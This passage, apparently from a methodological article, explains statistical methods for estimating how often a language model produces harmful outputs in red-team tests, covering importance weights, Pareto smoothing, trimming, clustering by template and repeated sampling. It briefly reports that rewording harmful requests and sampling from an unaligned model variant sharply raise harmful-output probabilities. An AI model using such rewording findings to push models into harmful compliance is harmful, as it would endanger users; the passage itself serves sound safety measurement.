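2. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for the upper tail of a distribution. Its shape parameter is k, the *tail index* calculated earlier for Pinterest's scores, and the variance is finite if k is below 0.5.
3. Replace the M largest weights with evenly spaced quantiles of the fitted distribution, none larger than the largest original weight. This smoothing reduces the influence of one extreme draw at the cost of some bias.

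In the exponential example, if the test's probabilities fall r times as fast as the traffic's, k is 1 − 1/r, which is 0.5 when r is 2 and 0.67 when r is 3. Smoothed weights had a smaller typical error than the original weights at each of several values of r, with 1,000 simulations per value.

The number of draws needed for a reliable smoothed estimate is roughly 10^(1/(1−k)), which is 100 when k is 0.5, about 2,200 when k is 0.7 and 100,000 when k is 0.8. The usual warning threshold is 0.7, partly because of this rapid growth and partly because bias, which a standard error does not measure, dominates the error above 0.7. Even at 0.7, halving the error takes about ten times as many draws, compared with four times as many for an ordinary average. The threshold also matched results from models of 105 proteins measured in breast tumours, where the estimated errors were accurate when the estimated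 k was below 0.7 but not when it was above.

For a harmful-output rate, testers should estimate k both for the weights and for the products of weight and outcome, and rely on the larger value. The self-normalised estimate is the sum of those products divided by the sum of the weights, and the sum whose terms have the heavier tail determines how stable the ratio is.

In the missing-language example, none of this helps in the 67% of samples without the group. The 134 largest weights in those samples are all 0.98, so there is no tail to fit. Even a sample with one weight of 100 has a jump rather than a tail, and the proof that the smoothed estimator converges assumes that the weights have a continuous distribution. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* acknowledges that a thick tail can look thin in a small sample, but reports seeing this in its applications only with very small samples. Red-team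 tests could be more exposed to this problem, because if testers set a separate sampling rate for each category of prompt, the weights take only a few distinct values, and the rare values can't be inferred from the common ones.

### How many draws are enough

*Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) derives the required sample size directly from the two distributions, using their χ²-divergence, a measure of mismatch equal to the variance of the weights under the selection distribution. One plus this divergence is Kish's design effect computed from the distributions. This design effect is only 2.96 in the missing-language example, so 2,000 draws seem ample. But the paper's result, like the bound from Agapiou and colleagues, limits the absolute error, which is little help for a rate of 0.6%.

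Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, instead use the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, the average logarithm of the weight over the target distribution. They prove that about e^D draws are necessary and sufficient for a small absolute error, provided the logarithms of the weights stay close to their average. For a rare event, D is calculated from the target distribution restricted to that event.

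In the missing-language example, the restricted distribution contains only harmful cases. Its probabilities relative to the test's are w/θ, which is about 16,800 for the 67% of harm in the one language and 164 for the rest. Averaging the logarithms gives

e^D = e^(0.67 × ln 16,800 + 0.33 × ln 164) ≈ 3,700

The 2,000 draws fall short of this, but 3,700 would not be enough either, because the logarithms are far from their average. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* gives an exact condition, that the number of draws must be large compared with w/θ for nearly all harmful cases, not just on average. Here that means far more than 16,800 draws. By the ordinary variance formula, a standard error of 10% of θ would take about 1.1 million draws, while uniform sampling would need about 16,700 for the same precision.

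#### Checks that use only the sample

Chatterjee and Diaconis note that practitioners seldom know enough about the target distribution to calculate D. They also show that the usual substitute, a variance estimated from the sample, is unreliable. For any tolerance, however small, there is a sample size at which the estimated variance of the known-total estimator will probably fall below that tolerance, no matter how badly the two distributions match. The proof gives only an enormous upper limit on that sample size, so it shows that the estimated variance can mislead but not how often it does in practice.

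In their numerical example, the target distribution was the number of heads in 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, and the selection distribution used a fair coin. They estimated the average weight, which is known to be 1, with up to a million draws. The estimated standard error stayed fairly small throughout, even at sample sizes where the actual error was large.

As an alternative, they suggest dividing the largest weight in the sample by the sum of the weights, averaging this ratio over many simulated samples, and requiring the average to be below a threshold such as 0.01. In the missing-language example, a single sample without the group has a ratio of 0.0005 and passes, but the average over many samples is 0.016, which fails. Repeating the draw is easy because the ratio needs only the weights, not outputs or labels. The test is still too lenient for a rare harm because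 the average falls below 0.01 at about 8,000 draws, when the standard error is still larger than θ.

Chatterjee and Diaconis give a counterexample to their own test, and it resembles the case of the missing language. A sampler chooses uniformly from N items, one of which makes up about half of the target distribution. Until the number of draws is comparable to N, most samples miss that item, so their observed weights are all equal, and the ratio is tiny even on average.

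Red-team testers often have an advantage over the practitioners that Chatterjee and Diaconis had in mind. If the target distribution is a log of real prompts and the testers know the sampling rule, they can calculate any logged prompt's weight without running the model on it. Among 2,000 prompts drawn uniformly from the traffic in the example, about 40 would be in the neglected language, each with a weight of 100. The average weight in that unlabelled sample would be close to 2.96, and the testers would see from the largest weight that the true design effect could be as high as 100. They could then raise the sampling rate for those prompts before collecting any labels.

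## Weights that are estimated, adapted to results or trimmed

In the missing-language test, the testers knew the target and selection distributions exactly and fixed the sampling rule before the first draw. Real tests often don't meet these conditions. Testers may estimate the weights from data, change the sampling rule after seeing harmful outputs, cap the largest weights, or include prompts whose weights nobody can compute. Some of these choices bias the estimate, and some raise or lower its variance. Kish's formula uses only the final list of weights, so it can't show which of these effects occurred.

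### Errors in the target share

The 5% share of flagged prompts in the running example is usually estimated by running the classifier on a sample of logged traffic. If the share is wrong, both weights are wrong. The table applies different assumed shares to the same 2,000 judged outputs, of which one of the 1,000 from ordinary prompts and 100 of the 1,000 from flagged prompts were harmful.

| Assumed flagged share | Estimated rate | Kish design effect | Kish effective sample size |
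|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.348% | 1.90 | 1,051 |
| 4% | 0.496% | 1.85 | 1,083 |
| 5% (correct) | 0.595% | 1.81 | 1,105 |
| 6% | 0.694% | 1.77 | 1,127 |
| 10% | 1.090% | 1.64 | 1,220 |

Doubling the flagged share from 5% to 10% raises the estimate by 83% but lowers Kish's design effect by only 9%. The badly wrong estimate therefore looks slightly more precise by Kish's measure. Each extra percentage point of flagged share adds 0.099 percentage points to the estimate, because the harm rates of flagged and ordinary prompts differ by 9.9 percentage points. Kish's design effect depends mostly on the weight of ordinary prompts, which hardly changes.

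Random error in the estimated share adds variance to the harmful-output rate. If the testers run the classifier on 1,000 uniformly sampled log entries, the share has a standard error of 0.69 percentage points, which alone would give the harmful-output rate a standard error of 0.068 points. With fixed groups of 1,000, the rate's total standard error then rises from 0.106 to 0.126 points. With 10,000 log entries, it rises only to 0.108. Classifying a prompt takes far less work than generating and judging an output, so testers can usually sample enough log entries to make this part of the error negligible. Logs from the wrong users or the wrong year bias the share, and sampling more entries from them doesn't reduce that bias.

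Survey statisticians use the term *two-phase sampling* for a test that scores a large pool of logged prompts and then samples from the pool. Statistics Canada surveys Aboriginal people this way, using the long-form census as the first phase. Haziza and Beaumont (2017), in *Construction of Weights in Surveys*, note that a person's overall chance of selection is then generally unknown, because the second-phase chance can depend on who entered the first phase. Testers can make the estimate without it by dividing each result by its first-phase probability times its second-phase probability for the pool they drew. This gives the right average for each pool, and therefore over all pools.

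#### Selection probabilities from a classifier

A classifier can affect the weights in two ways, with different risks. In the running example, it sorts prompts into groups, and the testers choose the sampling rate for each group. Its mistakes about which prompts are dangerous make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, as long as the same classifier sorts both the traffic and the test prompts.

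The other use is to reconstruct a selection process that nobody recorded. Given an old collection of test prompts and a sample of traffic, testers can train a classifier to tell them apart and convert its predictions into estimated weights. Medical researchers do something similar when they estimate each patient's probability of receiving a treatment, called the *propensity score*, and weight by its inverse. *Application of Propensity Score Models and Causal Estimators in Observational Studies* (2026) states that the estimate converges to the right value only if the model of the probabilities is correct. Estimated probabilities close to 0 or 1 produce extreme weights.

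Suppose half of the flagged traffic is mild, with a 2% harm rate, and half is severe, with an 18% rate, but severe prompts make up 80% of the flagged prompts in the collection. A classifier that uses only the flag would assign the usual weights of 1.9 and 0.1. Flagged prompts in the collection would produce harmful outputs 14.8% of the time, so the estimate would average 0.835% instead of 0.595%, but Kish's design effect would still be 1.81.

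### How estimated weights can reduce variance

Estimated weights can also give a more precise estimate than the true ones. If the testers sample 2,000 prompts uniformly from traffic, every true weight is 1. By chance, the sample may contain 110 flagged prompts instead of the expected 100. Post-stratification corrects this by giving flagged prompts a weight of 0.909 and ordinary ones 1.005. Removing the variance due to the chance mix of groups lowers the standard error from 0.172 to 0.165 percentage points. Kish's formula gives a design effect of 1.0005 for this sample, which implies a tiny loss of precision, but the weighting reduces the variance by about 8%.

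Little and Vartivarian found the same effect when weighting for nonresponse. Survey statisticians sort people into cells, such as age groups, and weight the respondents in each cell by the inverse of its response rate. The effect on a mean depends on what the cells predict:

| | Cells barely predict the outcome | Cells predict the outcome well |
|---|---|---|
| Cells barely predict nonresponse | Little change | Variance falls |
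| Cells predict nonresponse well | Variance rises | Bias and variance both fall |

Kish's formula describes only the lower left cell of the table. In the lower right cell, where weighting is most useful, the weights vary widely and the formula assigns a large penalty to an adjustment that improves precision. In simulations with 1,000 samples for each setting, the weighted mean had a much smaller total error than the unweighted mean whenever the weighting cells were related to both response and outcome.

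An output that never gets judged is the red-team equivalent of nonresponse. This happens, for example, when a provider's content filter rejects the text that a judge model is supposed to assess. Suppose that in a uniform sample of 2,000, the judge labels every output from the 1,900 ordinary prompts but only half of those from the 100 flagged ones. The unweighted share of harmful outputs among those judged would average about 0.35%. Doubling the weight of the judged flagged outputs restores the average to 0.595%, provided the unjudged flagged outputs are harmful as often as the judged ones.

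Contrary to the table, weighting raises the variance in this case, increasing the standard error from about 0.13 to 0.23 points. Little and Vartivarian assume the same variance in every cell, but here the weights give more influence to the most variable group. Weighting is still worthwhile because it reduces the total error, including bias, from about 0.28 to 0.23 points.

#### Measured design effects after calibration

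Post-stratification is a special case of *calibration*, which adjusts weights so that the weighted sample matches known population totals. In *A design effect measure for calibration weighting in single-stage samples*, Henry and Valliant (2015) tested Kish's formula on calibrated weights in two simulations. One had a yes-or-no outcome, whether a person received Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. The population was 21,588 respondents to a national health survey. Henry and Valliant drew 10,000 simple random samples of 500 people and 10,000 of 1,000, and post-stratified each into 15 groups by age and ethnicity. The share receiving Medicaid ranged from 2.4% to 31.8% across the groups.

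The post-stratified estimates had design effects of 0.91 with 500 people and 0.88 with 1,000. Part of the reduction below 1 came from sampling without replacement from a small population, since the unweighted estimates already had design effects of 0.97 and 0.95. Post-stratification reduced the variance by a further 6% to 7%. The reported errors imply that Kish's formula gave about 1.03 and 1.02. The published table compares these figures with the design effects of the unweighted estimates, which they exceed by 6% and 7%. They exceed the design effects of the post-stratified estimates by roughly 13% and 15%. A measure that includes the relation between the outcome and the calibration groups was within 1.5% of the simulated values.

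The errors are modest because age and ethnicity predict Medicaid only moderately well. The other simulation used financial data from tax-exempt organisations and calibrated on total revenue to estimate total expenses. The correlation between revenue and expenses was 0.99. The true design effect was 0.02, while Kish's formula gave about 1.3. Henry and Valliant advise caution with the formula whenever a design deliberately relates the weights to the outcome.

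#### Treating estimated weights as known

Standard software usually treats the weights as fixed when it calculates a standard error. In the examples above, the result is too small when the flagged share comes from a separate traffic sample (0.106 instead of 0.126 points) and too large when post-stratification adjusts the test sample itself (0.172 instead of 0.165 points).

Medical statisticians have studied this problem with propensity scores. According to *Variance reduction in randomised trials by inverse probability weighting* (Williamson, Forbes and White, 2013), weighting by estimated scores in a randomised trial always increases precision in large samples, even though the true probabilities are known. A variance formula that ignores the estimation does not reflect this gain. *On variance of the treatment effect in the treated* (Reifeis and Hudgens, 2020) shows that treating the weights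 as known gives standard errors that are too large for the average effect over everyone, but possibly too small for the average effect among those treated. *On the Conservativeness of Robust Variance Estimators* extends this result to survival times.

One remedy is the *bootstrap*, which resamples the data many times and repeats the whole calculation each time, including estimating the weights. In the simulations of *Bootstrap vs asymptotic variance estimation when using propensity score weighting*, the bootstrap's standard errors tended to be more accurate than the formula's for samples of 250 to 1,000, and about as accurate for samples of 5,000 or more. For a harmful-output rate, testers would have to resample the traffic logs as well as the judged prompts. Resampling only the judged prompts would again give 0.106.

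### An effective-sample-size cutoff with estimated weights

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used chat logs to study whether users leave a conversation after a model refuses a request. The study covers 15 models and three pools of conversations from two public collections, in 19 combinations of model and pool. Because models respond partly at random, the same prompt sometimes gets a refusal and sometimes an answer. Kireyev estimated each conversation's probability of refusal from the text of its first prompt and a moderation score, and weighted the comparison by the inverse of that probability.

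The main results include only combinations with at least 500 refusals, an effective sample size of at least 100 among the refused conversations, and a 95% interval no wider than 12 percentage points. Thirteen of the 19 combinations qualified. The effective sample size serves only to screen out combinations in which a few conversations dominate the result. The intervals come from a separate calculation that uses the outcomes.

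One of the failures, Llama-2-13b-chat, shows why the screen needs the other conditions. The model refused 68% of the risky prompts, leaving 1,608 refusals but too few answered conversations to compare them with. The effective sample size for the refused conversations doesn't reflect this shortage, but the interval did, at 23 points wide. None of the three conditions tests whether the estimated probabilities are right. Kireyev addresses that separately by comparing four estimators and calculating how strong an unmeasured influence on refusals would have to be to overturn each result.

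### Choosing later prompts in light of earlier results

Testers who find a harmful output naturally want to try more prompts of the same kind, so the selection distribution changes during the test. Let q_t be the distribution for draw t, which may depend on every earlier prompt and output. If the testers weight the draw by p(x)/q_t(x), q_t cancels just as a fixed q does, and the weighted outcome averages θ whatever the earlier results were. The known-total estimator therefore remains unbiased, provided that the testers set and record q_t before they see the output and that q_t stays above zero for every prompt that can lead to harm. The errors of different draws are also uncorrelated, because each one averages zero given the draws before it. Statisticians call the running total of such errors a *martingale*.

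The usual theory of standard errors assumes independence, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. *Adaptive randomization methods for sequential multiple assignment randomized trials (smarts)* discusses this for clinical trials that assign more patients to treatments that seem to work. The ordinary large-sample results for weighted estimates don't apply to these trials, so the paper adjusts the weights so that a version of the central limit theorem for martingales applies.

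#### Why pooled weights depend on the outcomes

The weight of each draw must come from the sampling distribution used for that draw. Suppose a test has two rounds of 1,000 draws, and the first is split evenly between ordinary and flagged prompts. If any ordinary prompt produces a harmful output in that round, the testers take 80% of the second round from ordinary prompts. Otherwise they take 20%. They could weight each draw by its own round's probabilities, or pool the rounds and weight all 2,000 draws as though they came from one distribution with the combined shares.

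| Harmful outputs from ordinary prompts in round one | Chance | Kish design effect | Average estimate, own weights | Average estimate, pooled weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 3.16 | 0.548% | 0.527% |
| One or more | 39% | 1.48 | 0.668% | 0.651% |
| Overall | 100% | | 0.595% | 0.576% |

If each draw keeps its own weight, the weighted draws average exactly θ over the two cases. Pooling biases the estimate downwards because a harmful output in the first round reduces its own weight. That output leads the testers to draw more ordinary prompts, and the pooled weight of an ordinary prompt is then 1.46 instead of 2.71.

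Even with the correct weights, Kish's design effect is more than twice as high after a first round with few or no harmful outputs as after a round with more. The weights now depend on the outcomes, which violates the assumption of fixed weights in a new way. Kish standard errors tend to be larger for tests with lower estimates.

#### Adaptive tests with valid intervals

Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, use an adaptive method to estimate a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions with a valid confidence interval. They predict each answer from other models' past results and update the predictions after every question. The estimate is the average prediction plus a correction, which divides each observed prediction error by the probability of choosing that question. The predictions and probabilities may depend only on earlier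 results. Bad predictions widen the interval but do not bias the estimate.

In experiments by Wu and colleagues, the method needed up to five times fewer questions than uniform sampling for an interval of the same width. Its guarantee holds only for large samples and requires drawing with replacement. Wu and colleagues warn that improvised versions without replacement can produce intervals that miss the true value too often. A simple guarantee for finite samples can be useless. With 1,200 questions, it gave an interval of ±1.57 for an accuracy that must lie between 0 and 1. The experiments measured ordinary accuracy, and the large-sample approximation would be less reliable for a harm that appears only a few times in a sample.

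Kim and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by finishing the learning stage before they draw the evaluation sample. The selection distribution is then fixed, so the usual variance formulas for independent draws apply, but the learning runs don't contribute to the estimate. Failures can be concentrated enough to make the learning stage worthwhile. On one template, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b model involved the fraction 2/7.

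Research on *active testing* studies samples drawn without replacement from a fixed pool. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the plain average over actively chosen items is biased, and uses an estimator that corrects for the selection probabilities and the shrinking pool. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) likewise aims to estimate the full-pool average without bias, within a fixed labelling budget.

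An unbiased estimate can still be inaccurate. *Generative Active Testing* (2026) describes a design that chose a cluster of questions and then a question within it. Multiplying the two probabilities gave some extremely small values and therefore very unstable weights. The unbiased estimate had a larger error than a simple average that ignored the weights.

#### Stopping when a harmful output appears

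Recording the selection probabilities does not protect against a stopping rule that depends on the results. Suppose testers draw prompts uniformly from traffic until they get one harmful output, and then report one divided by the number of draws. At a true rate of 0.595%, they need 168 draws on average, but the reported rate averages

θ ln(1/θ) / (1 − θ) = 3.07%

The average estimated rate is five times too high because tests that find harm early give very large estimates. All the weights equal 1, so Kish's design effect is 1 regardless of when the test stops. If the testers instead stop at the k-th harmful output after N draws, with k at least 2, the estimate (k − 1)/(N − 1) is unbiased, but only for equally weighted draws.

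A rule that stops sampling once the interval is narrow enough also depends on the results. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a tool for evaluating software-engineering systems built on language models, uses such a rule, with a minimum number of runs and a limit on cost. For a rare harm, the rule could stop sampling far too early if the interval came from an ordinary standard error. With a minimum of 100 uniform draws, 55% of tests in the example would contain no harmful output when they reached the minimum. Their estimated standard error would be zero, so they would stop there with an estimated rate of 0%.

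### Trimmed weights

*Trimming* replaces every weight above some cap with the cap. Haziza and Beaumont say it is meant to improve efficiency when weights vary widely and have little relation to the outcome. Kish's formula works under the same conditions. In an enriched red-team test, the weights are strongly related to the outcome, so trimming can do more harm than good.

The table shows the running example under different caps. The example has 1,000 prompts in each group and uncapped weights of 1.9 and 0.1. Standard errors are in percentage points.

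| Cap | Kish design effect | Self-normalised average | Standard error | Known-total average | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.81 | 0.595% | 0.106 | 0.595% | 0.106 |
| 1.5 | 1.77 | 0.719% | 0.111 | 0.575% | 0.089 |
| 1.0 | 1.67 | 1.000% | 0.125 | 0.550% | 0.069 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 5.050% | 0.477 | 0.505% | 0.048 |

Each lower cap reduces Kish's design effect, but with the self-normalised estimator it increases both the bias and the true standard error. Capping the weights at 1.0 is equivalent to assuming that flagged prompts make up 9.1% of traffic instead of 5%. Results vary most among those prompts, so giving them more weight also raises the standard error.

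A cap of 0.1 makes all the weights equal, so the estimate is the unweighted share of harmful outputs. Haziza and Beaumont give the relative bias of an unweighted estimate as the correlation between outcome and selection probability, multiplied by the coefficients of variation of both. In the example this is 0.281 × 12.9 × 2.06, or about 7.5, so the unweighted estimate of 5.05% exceeds the true rate of 0.595% by about 7.5 times the true rate. The bias would be zero if the outcome and selection probability were uncorrelated.

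Trimming can only lower the known-total estimate, because its denominator stays at 2,000. With a cap of 1.0, the average estimate is 0.045 points too low, but the standard error falls from 0.106 to 0.069 points, and the total error, including bias, falls from 0.106 to 0.082 points. Trimming helps here because ordinary prompts contribute only 16% of the harm. If 0.62% of ordinary prompts and 0.12% of flagged ones led to harmful outputs, the same cap would reduce the average estimate from 0.595% to 0.316%. A sample with only one or two harmful outputs from ordinary prompts is poor evidence about which situation applies. The bias also stays the same as the sample grows, while the standard error shrinks. Pareto smoothing reduces extreme weights more gradually, but it also accepts some bias in exchange for a smaller standard error.

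Comparing trimmed and untrimmed results can still be informative. Kireyev limited the estimated refusal probabilities to between 0.02 and 0.98, so no inverse exceeds 50. He then repeated the analysis without conversations whose probabilities fell outside 0.1 to 0.9. In the 13 main combinations, the estimated effects changed by a median of 1.0 percentage point and at most 3.0. In the excluded data for Claude-1, the estimated loss of users after a refusal fell from 25.1 to 12.6 points, so about half of it depended on conversations with extreme probabilities. Dropping those conversations also changes the population that the estimate describes, so the two figures could differ even in a perfect analysis.

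### Prompts with no computable weight

Many red-team prompts come from people who write them by hand or from software that searches for failures. Their weights are usually impossible to compute because both p(x) and q(x) are missing. Nobody knows the probability that a tester would write a particular prompt, and the exact text may never appear in traffic.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, stated that any red-teaming method can be used to estimate a probability by importance sampling, as long as the ratio of each prompt's target probability to its selection probability can be computed. They met this condition by using very simple inputs, with each token (a word or piece of a word) drawn independently from a specified distribution. They estimated the probability that a small model with one, two or four layers would produce a particular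 next token. They used about four billion random inputs per distribution to establish the true probabilities, which lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could then use up to about 65,000 model runs.

Importance sampling gave better estimates than both plain sampling and methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activity. It still depends on finding inputs that produce the event, and if the search fails, the estimate will probably be zero. Wu and Hilton acknowledged that independent tokens and single-token outputs differ greatly from the behaviour people worry about.

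Several later studies satisfy the condition by sampling outputs instead of prompts. For a fixed prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every output it could write. If testers sample from an altered, less safe version of the model, they can compute each output's probability under both versions and weight the outputs to represent the original model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* does this for harmful queries, and *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) does it for models that act as agents. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) instead continues the work on random inputs, using trained models and adaptively sampling their internal activity. The last two papers both stress that finding a failure does not establish how often it occurs.

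Output sampling estimates h(x), the probability of harm for one prompt. Testers still need prompts with known weights to turn these estimates into a harmful-output rate. The method gives a precise estimate for a hand-written prompt even if that prompt does not occur in the target distribution.

Giving hand-written prompts the weight of a sampled group can bias the estimate. For example, testers might run their prompts through the classifier and give the flagged ones the usual weight of 0.1. This assumes that hand-written flagged prompts lead to harm as often as flagged prompts from real users, but skilled testers try to write prompts that lead to harm more often. If their prompts succeeded 40% of the time instead of 10%, the estimate would be 2.1%, more than three times the true rate, and Kish's design effect would still be 1.81.

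Hand-written prompts can improve the estimate even when they are left out of it. Testers can use the failures they find with these prompts to train a better risk score, apply it to logged traffic, and draw a new sample, recording each prompt's selection probability. A poor set of failures would then make the sampling less efficient but would not bias the estimated rate, because every prompt in the estimate comes from the log and has a known weight.

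## Related prompts, repeated outputs and judging errors

Even with exact weights, Kish's weighting formula can miss uncertainty because it treats every judged output as a separate, correctly labelled observation. Many red-team prompts are variants of one another, testers often collect several outputs per prompt, and judges make mistakes, but none of this changes the weights.

### Variants of one template

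Red-teamers often write a small number of templates and fill each with different topics or phrasings. Survey statisticians call a group of related observations a *cluster*. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, is the correlation between two outcomes from the same cluster. It is 0 if the template makes no difference to the outcome and 1 if all of a template's variants have the same outcome.

The sum of b outcomes from one cluster contains b variances of σ² and b(b − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by b² gives the variance of their mean:

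(σ²/b) × [1 + (b − 1)ρ]

The bracket is Kish's clustering factor, the amount by which clustering multiplies the variance σ²/b that independent outcomes would give. If the 2,000 prompts in a test are 20 variants of each of 100 templates, and ρ is 0.1, the factor is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The test then estimates the rate about as precisely as 690 independent prompts would. Adding more variants of the same 100 templates helps less and less, because the effective sample size can never exceed 100/ρ, or 1,000.

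A ρ of 0.1 is a strong correlation for a rare harm. If one variant of a template produces a harmful output, the probability that another variant does too is θ + ρ(1 − θ). When the harmful-output rate θ is 0.595%, this probability is 10.5%, about 18 times the rate for a random prompt.

Clustering arises when testers choose templates or whole conversations and then take several prompts from each. Similarity between prompts does not cause it by itself. If testers draw each prompt independently from a traffic log, the outcomes are uncorrelated even if the log is full of near-copies.

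Kaur (2026) applies the clustering factor to safety benchmarks in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, because their prompts often come from a limited set of templates and paraphrases. If ρ is 0.1, the factor is 1.9 for clusters of 10 prompts and 3.4 for clusters of 25. At 3.4, AdvBench, a benchmark of 520 harmful requests, would have an effective sample size of about 153 independent prompts. Kaur assumes the value of 0.1 rather than measuring it on any benchmark, so these figures only illustrate how much clustering could reduce the effective sample size.

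Kaur also points out that clustering makes a test more likely to find no harmful outputs. Suppose 1% of templates fail on a tenth of their variants and the rest never fail, for a harmful-output rate of 0.1%. A test with 2,000 independent prompts would find no harmful outputs 14% of the time. A test with 20 variants of each of 100 randomly chosen templates would find none 41% of the time. Treating the clustered test as 694 independent prompts, its effective sample size, gives 50% instead. Kaur calls this kind of substitution a first-order heuristic and prefers a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary between clusters.

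#### Combining weights and clusters

In 1987 Kish combined the two corrections by multiplying them:

design effect = (1 + CV²) × [1 + (b̄ − 1)ρ]

Here b̄ is the average number of prompts per cluster. In the running example, with 100 templates of 20 variants each and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1.81 × 2.9 = 5.25, so the effective sample size is 381.

The equal-variance model of Gabler and colleagues gives a similar product if outcomes from the same cluster have correlation ρ and outcomes from different clusters are uncorrelated. The only difference is that their result has b* in place of b̄:

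b* = Σ (total weight of each cluster)² / Σ w²

They proved that b* is never larger than a weighted average of the cluster sizes. If all clusters are the same size, that average equals b̄, so for a positive ρ Kish's formula gives an upper limit on the design effect, which is what they mean by calling it conservative. For example, if each template has 10 ordinary and 10 flagged variants, b* is about 11 and the clustering factor is 2.0 instead of 2.9. The design effect equals the limit if all variants of a template have the same weight.

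Kish's formula can underestimate the design effect when clusters differ in size. For example, a set of 2,000 equally weighted prompts might contain 10 variants from each of 90 templates and 110 from each of another 10. The average cluster still has 20 prompts, so Kish's clustering factor remains 2.9 at a ρ of 0.1. But b* is 65, so the model's factor is 7.4.

The equal-variance assumption is as doubtful with clusters as without them. Suppose that half of the 100 templates are ordinary and half are flagged, and that ρ is 0.1 within each group. Clustering then multiplies the variance in both groups by 2.9, which raises the standard error of the stratified estimate from 0.106 to 0.181 percentage points. The product formula gives 0.394 points because its weighting factor is too large. In the missing-language example, the weighting factor was far too small, and a clustering factor would not correct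 that.

Testers may also be unable to estimate ρ for ordinary prompts, where it matters most because those prompts contribute most of the variance. They typically produce only one harmful output in total, which isn't enough to tell whether failures cluster by template.

### Several outputs from one prompt

Outputs from the same prompt also form a cluster. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports results for 328 prompts with five sampled responses each, or 1,640 responses. In four cases the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Counting these as four prompts out of 328 gives a rate of 1.2%, with an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. Users see individual responses, so the rate per response also matters, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. If a prompt counted as a case when any of its five responses was harmful, the rate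 per response could be from 0.24% to 1.2%. In a preliminary review of nine such disclosures, Kaur found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator, and no information about clustering.

The total variance has a part that comes from the choice of prompts and a part that comes from the randomness of the outputs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls these data noise and prediction noise, and relates them through the law of total variance. For N prompts drawn from the target distribution, with R outputs each, the variance of the estimated rate is

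(1/N) × [Var_p(h) + E_p(h(1 − h))/R]

where h is a prompt's own probability of harm. The first term in the bracket is the variance *between* prompts, and the second is the variance *within* prompts, divided by the number of outputs. Extra outputs reduce only the second term. Without the division by R, the two add up to θ(1 − θ), and ρ is the share that lies between prompts.

The harm rates in the running example do not determine this split. Every flagged prompt could have a 10% chance of producing a harmful output and every ordinary prompt a 0.1% chance, which gives a ρ of 0.079. Or one flagged prompt in ten and one ordinary prompt in a thousand could produce a harmful output every time while the others never do, which gives a ρ of 1. The table shows standard errors in percentage points for uniform samples in both cases.

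| Sample | Equal risk within each group | The same prompts always fail |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 prompts, one output each | 0.172 | 0.172 |
| 200 prompts, ten outputs each | 0.225 | 0.544 |
| 200 prompts, one output each | 0.544 | 0.544 |
| 200 prompts, unlimited outputs each | 0.153 | 0.544 |

If the same prompts fail every time, nine extra outputs per prompt add no information about the harmful-output rate. Kish's weighting formula gives an effective sample size of 2,000 for both of the first two rows, because each has 2,000 equally weighted judged outputs.

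In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured the split on programming tasks. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent problems, with two versions of the instructions, and submitted every program to an automatic judge. The median ρ was 0.744, and on average a model's five runs either all succeeded or all failed on about 80% of the problems. Treating a model's 495 runs as independent made the 95% interval about half as wide as it should be for predicting performance on new problems. For performance on these 99 problems, the same interval was about twice as wide as necessary, because the choice of problems adds no uncertainty. For the median model, even unlimited repetition would narrow the interval for new problems by only 14%.

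These figures come from a low sampling temperature (a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are), and ρ would probably be lower at a higher temperature. ρ could also be very different for harmful outputs.

Zhou and colleagues also derived the best number of outputs per prompt for a fixed budget:

√[(variance within / variance between) × (cost of a new prompt / cost of an output)]

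With a traffic log, a new prompt takes almost no effort to get, so one output per prompt is best. Repeating prompts is more worthwhile when experts have to write or check each one. Testers also need repeated outputs to estimate ρ, and Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs per problem for this purpose.

#### Variation on harmful requests

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests. Each model responded to every request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Depending on the model, the verdict (refusal, partial answer or full compliance) varied across the 20 outputs for 18% to 28% of the requests. At the highest temperature alone, the verdict varied across the five seeds for 13% to 24% of the requests.

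Some of this variation came from the judge. At temperature zero, where a model should always choose its most probable next word, the verdict still changed for 5% to 12% of the requests. For one model, judge noise alone explained at least 9 of the 81 changes. For Llama 3.1 8B, replacing the judge lowered the share of requests with a changed verdict from 32% to 27%.

Rewording a request can change the results much more than repeating it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* describes an experiment in which another model rewrote 309 harmful requests 25 times each without trying to make them more effective. For one request, the estimated probability of a harmful output from Llama-3.1-8B was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the most harmful of the 25 rewordings. Choosing the most harmful rewording exaggerates the typical effect, but shifts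 of several orders of magnitude also occurred for other requests and models.

Sampling one output from each of several variants of a template usually reduces the uncertainty of the estimated harmful-output rate more than sampling the same number of outputs from one prompt. Outputs from two variants can't be more correlated than two outputs from the same prompt, and they are much less correlated if rewording changes the risk substantially.

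### Counting any success in many attempts

Researchers sometimes use repeated outputs to answer a different question, whether a prompt *ever* produces harm. In *Estimating Tail Risks*, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 StrongREJECT requests with greedy decoding (temperature zero). With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share rose from 1.6% to 63.9%.

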